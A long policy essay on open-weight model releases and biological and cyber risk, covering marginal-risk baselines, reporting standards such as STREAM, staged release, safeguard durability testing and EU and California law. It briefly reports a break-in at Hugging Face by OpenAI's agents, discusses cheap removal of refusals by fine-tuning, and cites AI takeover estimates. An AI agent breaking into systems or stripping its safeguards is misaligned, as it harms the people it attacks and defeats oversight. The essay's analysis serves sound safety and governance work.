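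The search-engine baseline shows how much risk open models as a group have added, which a government might want to know, but it exaggerates the effect of releasing one more model when similar ones are already public.

### A run of small releases

Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous skills, and a model becomes seriously dangerous at 70. Developers agree to release a model only if it scores at most 5 points above the best open model. Each new model scores 4 points higher than the last, about as much as the modified gpt-oss gained over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests.

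| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 70 | 4 | 20 |

Every release passes the rule, and the fifth reaches the danger level. With a new release every two months, this would take less than a year. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach High or beyond in this way, without any one of them standing out.

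A defender of marginal risk can answer that the measurement is at fault. If 70 really is dangerous, the step from 66 to 70 causes a lot of extra harm, and an accurate estimate of marginal risk would stop the fifth release. And if the benefits of each step do exceed its harm, the total benefit of all five exceeds their total harm.

This answer is correct in principle, but current tests are too limited to apply it. Developers measure scores, not harm, and nobody knows at what score harm starts to rise steeply. The margin of error on some biology tests is also several points, so five developers can each see a gain that could be chance while the harm from their releases adds up.

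This problem gets worse when several developers act at once. If two companies each have a model that scores 60 when the best open model scores 50, each can say that its own release adds nothing because the other will publish anyway. Both may be right, but the best open model's score still rises from 50 to 60.

### Fixed thresholds and frozen baselines

One solution is an absolute threshold. In the example, developers would release nothing that scores 70 or more, however good the existing open models are. A series of small increases cannot get past this rule, but someone has to decide what level of capability is dangerous and whether a model has reached it. OpenAI has published a definition of High, for example, but deciding whether a model meets it takes judgement as well as test scores. Another drawback is that once one developer has ignored the threshold and released a model that scores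 75, blocking another company's model that scores 72 prevents little harm and gives up that model's benefits.

Another solution is to freeze the baseline at a date. Developers would compare every new model with the best open model of, say, January 2026, so the second release in the table would be 8 points above the baseline and fail a 5-point limit. The advantage is that whoever sets the limit doesn't have to know where danger begins, only how far they are willing to go beyond a model whose effects people have had time to observe.

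But a baseline that is never updated amounts to an absolute threshold, since a limit of 5 points above a model that scored 50 is a limit of 55. The baseline soon stops reflecting what attackers can get, and developers who release after the baseline date face a stricter limit than those who released just before it. Updating the baseline once a year would fix these problems, but it would also let scores rise again, by up to 5 points a year instead of 4 points every two months. That slower pace would at least give defences such as DNA synthesis screening more time to improve.

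Both rules also need wide agreement. A developer that holds back alone loses users to competitors, and attackers can use the competitors' models.

### The case for openness

The broadest recent defence of open weights is a letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that companies wrote the letter after the release of Kimi K3 because they feared that Washington would restrict open models. The letter had 25 signatories on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026) and 77 within three days (PPC Land). By 3 August, Microsoft listed more than 270, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

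The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say hosted models also carry risks, because they can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

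Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that open models make more valuable, so the letter also reflects their commercial interests. Its demand for demonstrated harm is its weakest point for biology. That standard is sensible for fraud or spam, where society can observe the damage and respond, but if the first demonstrated harm is a pandemic, the response will come too late. The letter discusses cybersecurity at some length but does not mention biological weapons.

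The needs of independent research are a stronger argument for openness. Kapoor and colleagues explain that scientists need weights to study how a model works inside, and that they cannot repeat an experiment after a company retires the hosted model they used. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including when they are abusive, also requires a model without safety filters. Much of what is known about safeguard durability comes from tests on open models. Some questions, though, cannot be answered with weights alone and require the training data.

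The best practical example is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack code, and hosted models blocked their requests. So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would normally take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it mentioned, inside the company.

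Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its account is specific and plausible. The account is strong evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable open model, but weaker evidence for releasing ever stronger ones, because GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough. Operators could also reduce the problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted hosted model, although the sensitive data would then leave the company.

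According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to the case by arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already perform. This applies the marginal-risk argument to hosted models. If operators accepted it, each poorly safeguarded open release would become a reason to weaken safeguards elsewhere, and the baseline would rise again. NTIA rejected this kind of reasoning in 2024, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

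### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Dario Amodei replied on its behalf three days later, denying that the company had ever wanted a ban on open weights and calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

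He disagreed with the signatories about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects attackers to have the advantage. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even when it goes well. The Hugging Face case does not refute this point, because its staff could use a model's help within hours, and no open model can speed up a vaccine campaign that much.

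Amodei proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or hosted, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He says the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous, and that testing would have to be global and include China. His company, Anthropic, sells hosted models and could gain from rules that slow open competitors, but the tests would also apply to its own models.

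The two sides agree more than the argument around the letter suggested, since both oppose a ban and accept that released weights cannot be recalled. Neither says what should happen when a model fails. Amodei does not name a result that would block a release, and the signatories warn against "premature restrictions" without saying when a restriction would no longer be premature.

### Lives lost and other risks reduced

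An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, argues that openly releasing a model that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons could cause many deaths and still be worthwhile. It was written soon after Anthropic said that it could not rule out such an ability in Claude Opus 4.

The author estimates that open models at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-safeguarded hosted models existed. In most years nobody would die, but each year would carry a small chance of a catastrophe. The author takes COVID-19's death toll as 30 million and assumes that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths a year, so the remaining 70,000 or so must come from a larger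 increase in probability or from worse pandemics. The author calls the figure quite uncertain.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the author doubts that ordinary economic benefits would cover it. The argument for release depends instead on the larger danger that people might lose control of much more powerful AI systems. Open models let researchers outside the big companies work on preventing this, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from this and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

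The conclusion is fragile because it depends on an effect too small for anyone to measure. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, so reducing the danger by one part in 16,000 would offset 100,000 deaths. But increasing it by the same amount would double the loss, and the author admits that open models may also help outsiders build more powerful AI. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would also have little reason to accept the deaths.

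The author does not campaign for such releases and describes them as "a large tax in blood". The author argues that developers who release models this way should at least filter virology out of the training data, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and push for better DNA synthesis screening. The case for release would weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to hosted models. The author expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research.

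### Releasing in stages

Staged release falls between publishing the weights immediately and never publishing them. The developer gives access to a few testers, then to the public through its own servers, and publishes the weights last. NTIA says the purpose is to give researchers time to find risks at one stage before the next begins, and quotes a researcher who says such work usually takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

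Kimi K3 had a short staged release. Axios reported on launch day that Moonshot had already set the date for publishing the weights, eleven days later. The Decoder reports that Moonshot released them despite a warning from the British and American institutes about K3's safeguards. The warning was not necessarily a reason to withhold the weights, since K3 was well behind the best hosted models. But when the date is fixed in advance, test results are unlikely to affect the release. Staging reduces risk only if the developer decides beforehand which results would delay the weights, and gives testers enough time and access to modify the model.

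The lag between hosted and open models amounts to an unplanned staged release, because people can see what a hosted model does for some months before an open one matches it. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA recommended that the government track this lag and keep open the possibility of restrictions. However, a few months without harm are only partly reassuring if the hosted model's safeguards prevented it, since an open model would lack them.

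Özcan and colleagues suggest going further for the most capable models, with stricter conditions at each level of ability and, in some cases, weights released only to verified users for approved purposes. This would preserve much of the research value, but it depends on every recipient keeping the files secure. Meta limited access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, but they had leaked online by early March.

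## What a safety report on an open model should disclose and withhold

A model report should let an outsider judge whether a developer's tests support its decision to release the model. Reporting only that the model scored below experts is not enough, because the low score could come from refusals, poor prompting or an unusually strong group of experts. Nobody can recall published weights, so at least one competent outsider should see the evidence before the developer releases them.

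### The STREAM criteria

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The team included staff of METR, SecureBio and the research group GovAI, and consulted 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and one point for meeting a fuller version. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

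The first group has three criteria, which connect a test to a threat. The developer describes who might misuse the model, by what route and with what kind of help, and explains why the test measures that help. It also gives the scores that would show whether the model has the ability, and says whether it chose them before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. A model that scores lower probably lacks expert skill, but one that scores higher needs further testing, because the questions are easier than real laboratory work. Finally, the developer prints a sample question and answer, with any dangerous details removed, and says whether they are typical.

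Nine criteria cover how the test works. Under the first three, a developer reports the number of questions, the form of the answers, the scoring method, any departure from what the test's designers recommend, and who wrote and checked the answer key. The other six apply to written answers, three for human graders and three for automated graders. They cover who or what did the grading, the instructions, and how well human graders agreed with one another or automated graders agreed with people. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders favoured models from their own family.

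The three criteria on elicitation matter most for open weights. To meet them, the developer identifies the exact versions it tested and says whether they include the released version. It lists the safeguards that were on, any attempts to bypass them, and how far refusals affected the results. It also describes the prompts, tools, repeated attempts, fine-tuning and computing limits. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing versions with and without safeguards, partly because removing safeguards can damage a model. One OpenAI model scored higher on two of these tests with its safeguards than without them.

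The developer should report the average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions. The best score can matter more than the average because one correct dangerous answer may be enough. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's industry department (ISED), shows why the margin of error matters. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

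Five criteria cover comparisons. If people took the test, the developer should report their number, qualifications, scores and working conditions, including time and pay. Experts with little time or motivation would score low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. If no people took it, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison. STREAM allows a developer whose model is behind the frontier to compare it with a stronger one. This comparison is weak evidence of an open-weight model's safety if the stronger model is hosted and well safeguarded. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that such comparisons can have a "ratcheting" effect over successive releases.

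The last five criteria concern the decision, and a developer can meet them once for the whole report. The developer states its conclusion about risk, how each test contributed, and what results would have changed that conclusion. It says how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed. It also forecasts how much better prompts and tools could improve the model. For most models the forecast covers three to six months, but for open-weight models it must also cover the next 12 to 24 months, since outsiders can keep improving them.

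Version 1 of STREAM covers benchmarks but not uplift trials or red-teaming, in which people probe a model for weaknesses. It also grades only the reporting, so a report could get full marks even if the model is dangerous or the test is badly designed.

### How three reports from 2025 compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied version 1 of STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are hosted, and their developers wrote the reports before STREAM existed. Normally, at most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some depend on the kind of grader and others on whether there is a human comparison.

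Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met at all. The reporting on any single test met fewer criteria than the reports did combined. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

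Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.
- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later used a harder version, in which a model must find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use that version after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.
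- Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall.

None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. These gaps are serious because outsiders need this information to challenge the conclusion. METR made a similar complaint about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss. Other gaps would be easy to fix. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no expert score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave an expert score but no margins of error.

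All three people who compared the reports had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of good practice. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment and accepted that others might grade some criteria differently. They thought reports were becoming more detailed over time.

### What the Frontier Model Forum would keep private

STREAM allows a developer to withhold sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and confirms in the model report that it has done so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts the details by who should receive them. It reflects the preliminary views of the Forum's member companies.

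| Tier | Who receives the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question and field, general methods, models tested, participants' expertise, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and general information about how testers enhanced the model |
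| Private | Those who need it to reduce the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses, data used to train a model for biology tests, and private question sets |

The tier can change with the result. For instance, the Forum would normally publish the names of the models tested but might withhold the name of one with an exploitable weakness. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

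### Where the two approaches conflict

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish how they brought out a model's abilities, and give full marks only to a detailed account that includes any fine-tuning data. The Forum shares general information about such methods only within trusted networks and keeps the specific training data private. It acknowledges that many experts favour publication, and suggests developers could at least publish the hours spent and broad methods such as tool use.

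For an open-weight model, what to disclose and what to withhold depends on the modification. People already know how to remove refusals, so publishing how long this took and how much it raised the score reveals little. The data and settings used to train a copy on expert biology could save an attacker a lot of work, so the developer can withhold them, publish the cost and effect of the training, and let an independent body check the rest. That body should explain what it saw and whether the developer had to approve its statement, as OpenAI had to approve METR's.

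The conflict over threat models is smaller. STREAM requires a public description of the attacker, while the Forum restricts "fully specified" threat models. But STREAM's sample description, a small group of novices with about $15,000, doesn't specify an organism or method, so a developer could probably satisfy both.

STREAM also requires developers to explain publicly how the results led to the decision, whereas the Forum reserves detailed interpretation for trusted networks. STREAM's requirement is better justified. Knowing that a score of 55% would have stopped a release does not help anyone make a pathogen, and without that figure readers cannot check whether the developer followed its own rule.

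Deciding what to disclose is hardest when the result is bad. The Forum's preference for saying less is reasonable for a hosted model, because its operator can strengthen the safeguards or keep the model offline. If a developer published the weights of a model that had crossed a threshold, following the same rule would tell the public least when the release is most dangerous. The Forum also notes that some experts want more disclosure when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss with such a claim, and any developer who does the same should expect to publish more.

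### What to add for open weights

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that nearly all had a model card, but the safety sections often contained only general warnings. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, they proposed a "safety card" for open models.

Developers fill in the card. They list which other models influenced the new one, since a model trained on another's answers may pick up its refusal behaviour. They also describe refusal training, behaviour under attempted misuse, and known gaps in testing. In a section on open weights, they report whether testers confirmed that fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards, and how much training and effort this took. The card includes a warning that its results apply only to the original release, so anyone who publishes a modified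 copy should test it again.

The card is useful for hosting companies and others who build on a model, but it is not enough for biology. Its subject sections cover medicine, law and finance, self-harm and child safety. Benchmark results are optional, because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more informative. A developer could therefore complete the card without running a biology test. The card also has a space for the most effective way to bypass the safeguards. A public version should give only the general type, such as fine-tuning, because the Forum's private tier is meant for the specifics.

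A report on an open-weight model therefore needs STREAM's account of the tests, the card's information about modification, and some items that neither fully covers. The last column of the table shows which items are published advice and which are inferred from earlier evidence.

| Subject | What to disclose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | Separate scores for the model as released, with refusals removed, with search tools, and with further biology training | STREAM covers versions, safeguards and tools. The four separate scores are inferred from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss |
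| Assumed attacker | Skill, data and budget, and what the testers themselves spent | STREAM covers the type of attacker. The budget and spending are inferred from the same tests |
| Safeguard durability | Types of tampering tried, the data, computing and time each took, and whether it worked | The safety card covers effort. The separate measures are inferred from research on durability |
| Data filtering | Subjects removed, share of the data, stage of training, and how the developer checked the effect | Inferred from *Deep Ignorance* and OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss |
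| Other open models | Names, date of the comparison, and whether testers modified them too | STREAM allows comparisons between models. The date and modifications are inferred from the problems with marginal risk |
| Outside review | What reviewers could see and do, how long they had, what they left out, and their ties to the developer | ISED covers conflicts of interest. The rest is inferred from METR's review of gpt-oss |
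| Threshold | The result that would have stopped the release, and who applied the rule | STREAM covers the result. Naming the decision-maker is inferred from the same review |
| Changes after release | A forecast for 12 to 24 months, a contact for reporting flaws, and a warning about modified copies | STREAM and the safety card |

The entry on filtering needs figures. A developer who writes only that it "filtered hazardous data" could have removed nearly all the material on a subject, as in *Deep Ignorance*, or halved a few datasets, which made little difference to gpt-oss.

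The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to record which company served the model and any known details of the set-up. Hosts may store the weights at lower precision or allow shorter inputs, so the same model can do worse on one service than on another. A low score from a badly configured service therefore doesn't reliably show what the weights can do.

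The Network also advises evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Otherwise, the settings may suit those questions too closely, and the score may overstate the model's ability. A developer should report how it divided the questions.

### The same result reported badly and well

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of an invented model called Heron-2. A poor entry in its model report might read:

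> Heron-2 underwent extensive biological safety testing. It scored 31% on our internal virology benchmark, well below expert level, and we consider it safe to release.

A better entry, with equally invented numbers, might read:

> We tested whether Heron-2 could help a biology graduate work out why a laboratory experiment had failed. Four virologists from outside the company wrote and checked 120 short-answer questions. We keep these private, but a harmless example of the same kind is: "Yeast grew on one plate but not on another made the same day. What would you check?" Two other virologists graded the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and agreed on 93%. As released, Heron-2 scored 31% (95% interval 23–39%). It refused 34 questions, which we counted as wrong. After we modified it to stop refusing, it scored 44% (35–53%). Adding web search raised this to 47% (38–56%), and further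 training in biology raised it to 51% (42–60%). We ran each version once. Removing the refusals took two engineers three days and $400 of computing. The biology training cost $60,000, and the score was still rising slowly when we stopped. We assumed an attacker with skilled staff and $100,000. Fifteen virologists, with eight hours and internet access, scored a median of 55%. Before testing, we told the national AI institute that we would not release Heron-2 if any version scored above 55%. The strongest open-weight model available on 1 September 2026 scored 49% after the same modifications. The institute had ten days to read our questions and training records, and did not repeat the tests. Our safety committee approved the release by four votes to one. The dissenting member pointed out that the interval for the biology-trained version includes 55%, and that we expect outside developers to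 add about five points within two years.

Both entries include the score of 31%. The second also shows that refusals hid 13 points of ability and that a modified copy scored close to the experts. It gives readers grounds to disagree with the decision to release the model, because the developer followed its rule, but the rule did not account for the margin of error or the improvement the developer expected. The second entry would do well under STREAM even if the decision was wrong.

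### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the company privately and publish the details once it has issued a fix and users have had time to install it. The Forum similarly advises keeping the details of a model's weakness private until the developer has patched it or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

A 12-month wait before disclosing a vulnerability works for a hosted model, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model will be just as vulnerable when it ends. The wait still helps if others, such as DNA suppliers, can use it to prepare.

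The Forum's advice about naming the model is also hard to apply. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk, but advises against identifying a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. An open-weight model could meet both descriptions.

What a report discloses should depend on what the researchers found. A new way to remove refusals usually changes little, so researchers can report that it exists and withhold the instructions. Finding that a model can do a dangerous task its developer said it could not do is more serious. Naming the model could lead attackers to it, but withholding the name would leave hosting companies offering it without extra safeguards.

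Neither the Forum nor Chae and colleagues set out a full procedure for this situation, though the safety card has a space for a safety contact and a disclosure process. The following steps are inferred from their advice and from ISED's, which supports sending sensitive findings to developers and government institutes:

1. The researchers give the full evidence to the developer and a government institute before publishing anything.
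2. The developer stops distributing the affected version and, with the institute, warns the main hosting companies and the developers of popular modified copies. If the weakness could help someone get past an outside barrier such as DNA screening, they also warn the people who run it.
3. Once those groups have had time to act, the developer publishes a notice that names the affected versions, describes the danger in general terms and explains what hosts and users should do. It leaves out the method, the test questions and the model's answers.
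4. The developer corrects its model report, because its reasons for releasing the model may no longer hold.
5. The institute reviews from time to time whether the method still needs to stay private. It sets no automatic date for publication.

The notice in the third step may help an attacker choose a version, but it is the only way to reach everyone who runs a private copy. Involving an institute from the start makes it harder for a developer to stay silent just to avoid embarrassment. Keeping the weakness secret indefinitely would give limited protection, because anyone with the weights can test them and find it.

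## What developers publish and what the law requires

Few developers of open-weight models publish evidence as full as STREAM calls for. The broadest count comes from RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), in which Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly suit hosted models, overlook risks particular to open weights. They propose approaches proportional to those risks and check the families against four of these approaches (PE1 to PE4). One family met all four, and most met none.

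That means at least 19 families met none of the criteria and at most 17 met some of them. The count is good evidence that thorough testing is rare, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are, because a small model that could not help anyone make a pathogen counts as much as one of the strongest.

The family that passed is probably gpt-oss. OpenAI released it within the review period after testing modified copies, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such testing before release. Casper also co-wrote the RAND paper. This identification is inferred from a separate survey, however, and another developer may have done the same testing before April 2026.

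Some developers accept RAND's main point. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, cite its paper when they recommend designing evaluations specifically for open-weight releases.

### Five recent releases

The table lists the main public tests of five open-weight releases. It separates the developer's own tests from those by outsiders, who include competitors.

| Model | The developer's tests include | Outside tests include |
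|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Biology and cyber, on the released model and on modified copies | SecureBio tested a modified copy on biology, and METR reviewed OpenAI's methods |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Coding | SecureBio on biology refusals, CAISI and SaferAI on biology and cyber |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Reasoning, coding and images | UK AISI and CAISI on cyber, Reflection on biology |
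| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | Irregular and Epoch AI on cyber, Anthropic on how easily refusals weaken |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Biology ability and cyber | No independent check of the cyber result at launch |

OpenAI's documents remain the most informative. Its model card lists the reviewers' recommendations that the company did not adopt, so readers can judge its reasons.

The biology tests in the table differ a lot in what they can show. Moonshot's biology score for K3.1 Pro comes from a test of scientific ability, so it does not show whether the model would help with a prohibited request. For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, most of the public evidence on biological misuse comes from outsiders. One of them, Reflection, tested Kimi K3 and makes a competing model.

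Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the reasoning setting, sampling settings and tools used to get the model's benchmark scores, which shows that the company can report its methods precisely when it chooses to. Developers who follow STREAM give the same kind of detail about dangerous abilities.

The timing of a report also matters. At launch, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised a technical report with further details on training and evaluations. Moonshot then published that report together with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no chance to find a serious gap in the report and persuade Moonshot to fix it before release. A developer could avoid this by publishing the safety results when it launches the hosted version.

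Z.ai allowed more time for testing. On 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically for this skill by having it attempt cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published scores on two cyber benchmarks while its security partners tested the model.

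Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so Wagner has a connection to the company, but the delay itself is publicly documented.

It is less clear what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai said it had added safeguards that reject malicious requests, yet GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. In late October, after the model's release, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. A benchmark score published at launch may not convey what a model can do in a realistic setting like this.

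### An audit with too many differences

An independent audit can cover subjects that a developer leaves out. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined refusals, jailbreak resistance, dual-use knowledge and several other kinds of behaviour. It tested Kimi K3 in two set-ups and ran three other models under the same protocol for comparison.

In the first set-up, Moonshot hosted the model, with reasoning mode on and Moonshot's filter active. In the second, another company hosted the official weights, with reasoning off and no filter. The missing filter makes the second closer to private use. But the host, the reasoning mode and the filter all changed at once, so any of them could explain a difference in the results. A private user would also normally leave reasoning on, since it tends to improve answers.

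Running the tests on the same host with reasoning on and off, each with and without a filter, would separate the two most important causes. The audit also has only one author, so another group needs to confirm its findings. Agarwal published the test logs, which makes that easier.

### What the British and American institutes tested

UK AISI and CAISI published the most authoritative outside evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They called it preliminary. It covers only cyber capabilities, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

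K3's average scores put it between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models, but the gap between K3 and the leading models is sharper on the most serious outcome in ExploitBench, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. A developer who reported only the overall score of 32% would have left out the most reassuring part of the result.

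In the simulated company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that K3 can finish the exercise but not how often. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route for the attack.

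The institutes tested the American hosted models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which is the right choice for comparing abilities. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the difference in how much K3 and a hosted model would help an attacker could be much smaller than the gap in ability, and K3 might even help more.

The government institutes' assessment is of limited use for deciding whether K3 was safe to publish, and it does not amount to general approval of the model. It contains no biology results, and the institutes do not report fine-tuning the model to add dangerous skills. With more time and access to the weights, they could have tested a version without refusals and included biology tests.

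### Where the EU's open-source exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Duties that began to apply in August 2025 require developers of these models to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

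Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence is not open-source if it restricts who may use the model or requires some users to buy a separate licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls K3's licence restrictive, and Moonshot's terms for K3.1 Pro require a separate agreement with some large businesses. Moonshot therefore probably could not claim the exemption for K3.1 Pro, even if the model fell below the threshold. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence, which has no such conditions.

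Developers of a model that poses systemic risk have the same duties whether the model is open or hosted. As Tse and colleagues summarise them, developers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and intrusion. For an open model, this protection matters mainly before release, when the developer may still decide not to publish the weights.

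Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it, while Meta, which also publishes open-weight models, declined. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

The Code's safety chapter covers chemical and biological risks. It requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office a model report that describes the model, the tests and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It also asks for safeguards that withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. Evidence that an open-weight model usually refuses harmful prompts should therefore not be enough.

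The report goes to the regulator, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. This partly solves the problem of information hazards, since officials can read details that would be dangerous to publish. But independent researchers still cannot check the reasoning that led to a release, and STREAM's main purpose is to make such checks possible.

### A threshold that gpt-oss may not reach

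A threshold based on computation is easy to apply, but it is a rough guide to danger. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train the larger gpt-oss model. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate, the total was

2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This estimate is less than a third of the EU's threshold. Under the Act, the open model with the best-documented worst-case test may therefore not be presumed to need one. The estimate counts only the reported training hours, so the total counted under the Act could be higher.

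The EU's rules cover general-purpose models. A model that only predicts protein sequences is unlikely to count as general-purpose, even if it could be very useful for designing a pathogen.

People who modify a model can also become responsible for it. Tse and colleagues explain that a modifier becomes the provider under EU law once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A biology company that carried out major retraining might reach that level, but someone who removes refusals for a few hundred dollars would fall far short, even though that change could make the model much more dangerous. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

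### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties under the law.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | California's SB 53 |
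|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of the company | No minimum | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Open weights | Covered | Covered |
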